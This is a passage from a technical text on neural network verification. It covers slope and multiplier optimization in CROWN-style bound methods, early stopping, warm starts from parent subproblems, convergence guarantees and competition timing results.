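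The penalty on voltages and currents starts at epoch 50 of 1,000, and the penalty on generator output starts at epoch 300. The later start helps because generator output depends on products of voltages and currents, and the bounds on a product are looser when its factors have wide ranges. As the algorithm is written, CROWN bounds the violations once per epoch for about 950 epochs. With 20 slope steps per epoch, it would compute these bounds about 19,000 times, and the slope steps would need their own gradients.

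In the networks that predict generator settings, the penalty reduced the verified worst-case violation of generator power limits by at least 55% compared with networks trained without any worst-case penalty. This comparison gives little indication of how much optimized slopes would have added. Wong and Kolter's results suggest that optimized slopes would add less than usual, since training on a bound leaves few unstable neurons. Giraud and colleagues use the full α,β-CROWN only after training, when each network has to be verified once.

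### Stopping at the threshold

To prove $f(x)>c$, an optimizer can stop as soon as its bound exceeds $c$. With this rule, α-CROWN takes little longer than CROWN on an easy property, because it starts from CROWN's slopes and its first bound may already exceed $c$.

Le and colleagues measured such a case on the image decoder for radio links. They tested whether the average pixel error stays below each of seven thresholds between 0.25 and 0.40, using ten images, five noise levels and two descriptions of the uncertain input, which gives 700 properties in all. DeepPoly, which uses fixed slopes, proved 211 of them in about 0.10 seconds each. α-CROWN proved the same 211 in about 0.11 seconds each, because its first pass was enough every time. Further optimization proved none of the other 489, although some of those may be false.

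How the verifier described the input mattered far more. The radio channel rotates all the symbols of a transmission by the same unknown angle, up to 10 degrees in this test. When the verifier gave each symbol its own interval, which allows the symbols to rotate independently, both methods proved only 19 properties. When it treated the rotation as one shared input, both proved 192. Neither description led to any proofs unless the decoder had been trained to limit its sensitivity to its input. Depending on the network and the input region, an optimizer may therefore have nothing to improve or more looseness than it can remove.

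Early stopping gives a yes or no instead of a value. To find the size of the worst violation, Giraud and colleagues run a binary search over the threshold $c$, with a time limit for each query. Narrowing an interval of width 1 to 0.001 takes ten queries. The search lowers its upper limit only after a proof, so a query that times out makes the result looser but still correct. The last queries tend to be the slowest because their thresholds are close to the true value.

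When the bound stays below the threshold, a patience rule can end the run after a set number of steps without improvement. In the running example with a step size of 0.3, the bounds repeat the cycle $-1$, $-0.7$, $-0.8$, and a patience of three steps ends the run after step 4. A patience that is too short can end a run before it finds a proof. On the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, the first step of the example left the bound at $-2$ and the second raised it to $-1/2$, so a patience of one step would have missed the proof.

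### Starting from the parent's parameters

A subproblem differs from its parent by one split, so the parent's slopes and multipliers are usually good starting values. Take the running example on $[-2,1]$. The best slope for neuron 1 is $1/3$, which gives a bound of $-1$. In the branch $x+1\ge 0$ of a split on neuron 2, with $\beta=0$, the bound is

$$-\frac12-\frac32\,|2\alpha-1|.$$

Starting from the parent's slope, the bound is $-1$, and one gradient step of size $1/18$ raises it to $-1/2$. Starting from the area rule's slope of 0, the bound is $-2$, and the same optimizer takes three steps to reach $-1/2$. At 20 steps in each of 100,000 subproblems, saving two steps per subproblem removes 200,000 of the 2 million steps.

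The parent's slope for the split neuron itself needs more care. On $[-1,1]$, the parent reaches $-1/2$ with $\alpha=1/2$ for neuron 1. In the branch $2x+1\ge 0$, the neuron is linear and has no slope, and the bound at $\beta=0$ is $-1$, which is looser than the parent's. The lost slope can be turned into a split multiplier. If the neuron's output has a positive coefficient $a$, then $\beta=a(1-\alpha)$ in the branch $z\ge 0$ gives

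$$az-\beta z=a\alpha z,$$

which is the parent's line. In the branch $z\le 0$, $\beta=a\alpha$ has the same effect. With $a=1$ and $\alpha=1/2$, both branches start from $\beta=1/2$ and a bound of $-1/2$.

GEAR has a simpler safeguard against poor starts. It stores the larger of the new bound and the parent's bound, which is valid because the child's box lies inside the parent's. A short run in a child may therefore not improve the bound, but the stored bound is never looser than the parent's.

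### Where the gain flattens

For concave problems, theory predicts diminishing returns. The appendix to *GEAR* includes a standard result for projected supergradient ascent. Let $D$ be the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and $G$ the largest length of a supergradient. After $T$ steps of size $\eta/\sqrt T$, the best bound found is within

$$\frac{D^2+\eta^2G^2}{2\eta\sqrt T}$$

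of the optimum. With the best choice, $\eta=D/G$, this equals $DG/\sqrt T$, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps.

The guarantee is very loose. In the running example, the slope starts at distance $D=1/2$ from its best value and $G=3$, so the gap is at most $1.5/\sqrt T$. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 therefore takes 225 steps, but two steps of a well-chosen size reached the optimum. The guarantee applies to multipliers such as $\lambda$ in GEAR, and to $\beta$ once every neuron is split. It does not cover Adam, or the slopes of a deep network, because the bound may not be concave in those slopes.

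In experiments on the triangle relaxation, most of the gain comes within a few tens of steps. Xu and colleagues plotted a bound that passed the linear program's optimum after only a few steps. The comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that, with the pre-activation bounds fixed, there was little left to gain after 20 steps, though further steps could still have improved the pre-activation bounds themselves.

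On the collision-avoidance networks, Luna and auto_LiRPA reached visibly different bounds for two properties whose output bounds are small numbers, even though both used the same number of steps and the same initial learning rate. LeCates and Wu attribute this to small gradients near the optimum, where the order of operations can decide which local optimum a program reaches. More steps from the same starting point might not remove the difference.

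Even the first 20 steps can take a long time per additional image verified. In the CPU experiments of Kern and colleagues, α-CROWN's optimization took about 300 seconds per additional image on the MNIST network with Swish, about 580 seconds on the one with GELU, and 21 hours for a single image on the CIFAR-10 network with Mish. The time was worthwhile only where the starting bounds were already close to a proof.

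### Competition results and fixed time limits

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, compares complete tools on common benchmarks, with a time limit for each problem. According to LeCates and Wu, the top two tools in both 2024 and 2025 were α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, and both use auto_LiRPA to optimize slopes. NeuralSAT searches through on/off patterns like a logic solver and uses bounds to discard them. Because both tools optimize their bounds, the gap between their results does not measure the benefit of doing so. Lower-ranked tools differ from them in more than the optimizer. Splitting rules, cutting planes, attacks that find counterexamples, and GPU use also affect the number of problems solved.

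Hardware can change how many problems a method finishes within the same budget. LeCates and Wu ran Luna and auto_LiRPA for 20 steps on 200 problems from the cifar100 benchmark of the 2025 competition, with a limit of 300 seconds. On 40 CPU cores, Luna finished 170 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On a graphics processor, both finished all 200, Luna in 13 seconds on average and auto_LiRPA in 25. A program finished a problem if it returned bounds, whether or not they proved the property, and the experiment did not include plain CROWN. The results therefore show how fast the two programs run the steps and how tight the resulting bounds are, but not how many proofs the steps add.

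For small networks, starting the program can take longer than the optimization. On the collision-avoidance networks, Luna averaged 1.4 seconds on CPUs and auto_LiRPA 6.2, but most of that gap is startup time, which is about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 for auto_LiRPA. Without startup, their runs of more than 40 passes took about 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, so cutting the number of steps would save little time.

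The time limit can also decide which tool ranks first. GEAR solved 421 of 505 nonlinear problems within 180 seconds, while the commercial solver Gurobi solved 401. But GEAR takes several seconds to start, and it overtook Gurobi only after 35 seconds.

Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the optimizer by comparing fixed and optimized slopes in the same batched search. Optimizing the slopes gave a large speedup on the Deep network but only about a fivefold speedup on the hard Base properties. The corresponding test of GEAR is less specific because it added clipping and bounds that use the constraints at the same time, and it did not vary the number of steps. Together, the two additions raised the number of solved problems from 269 to 366.
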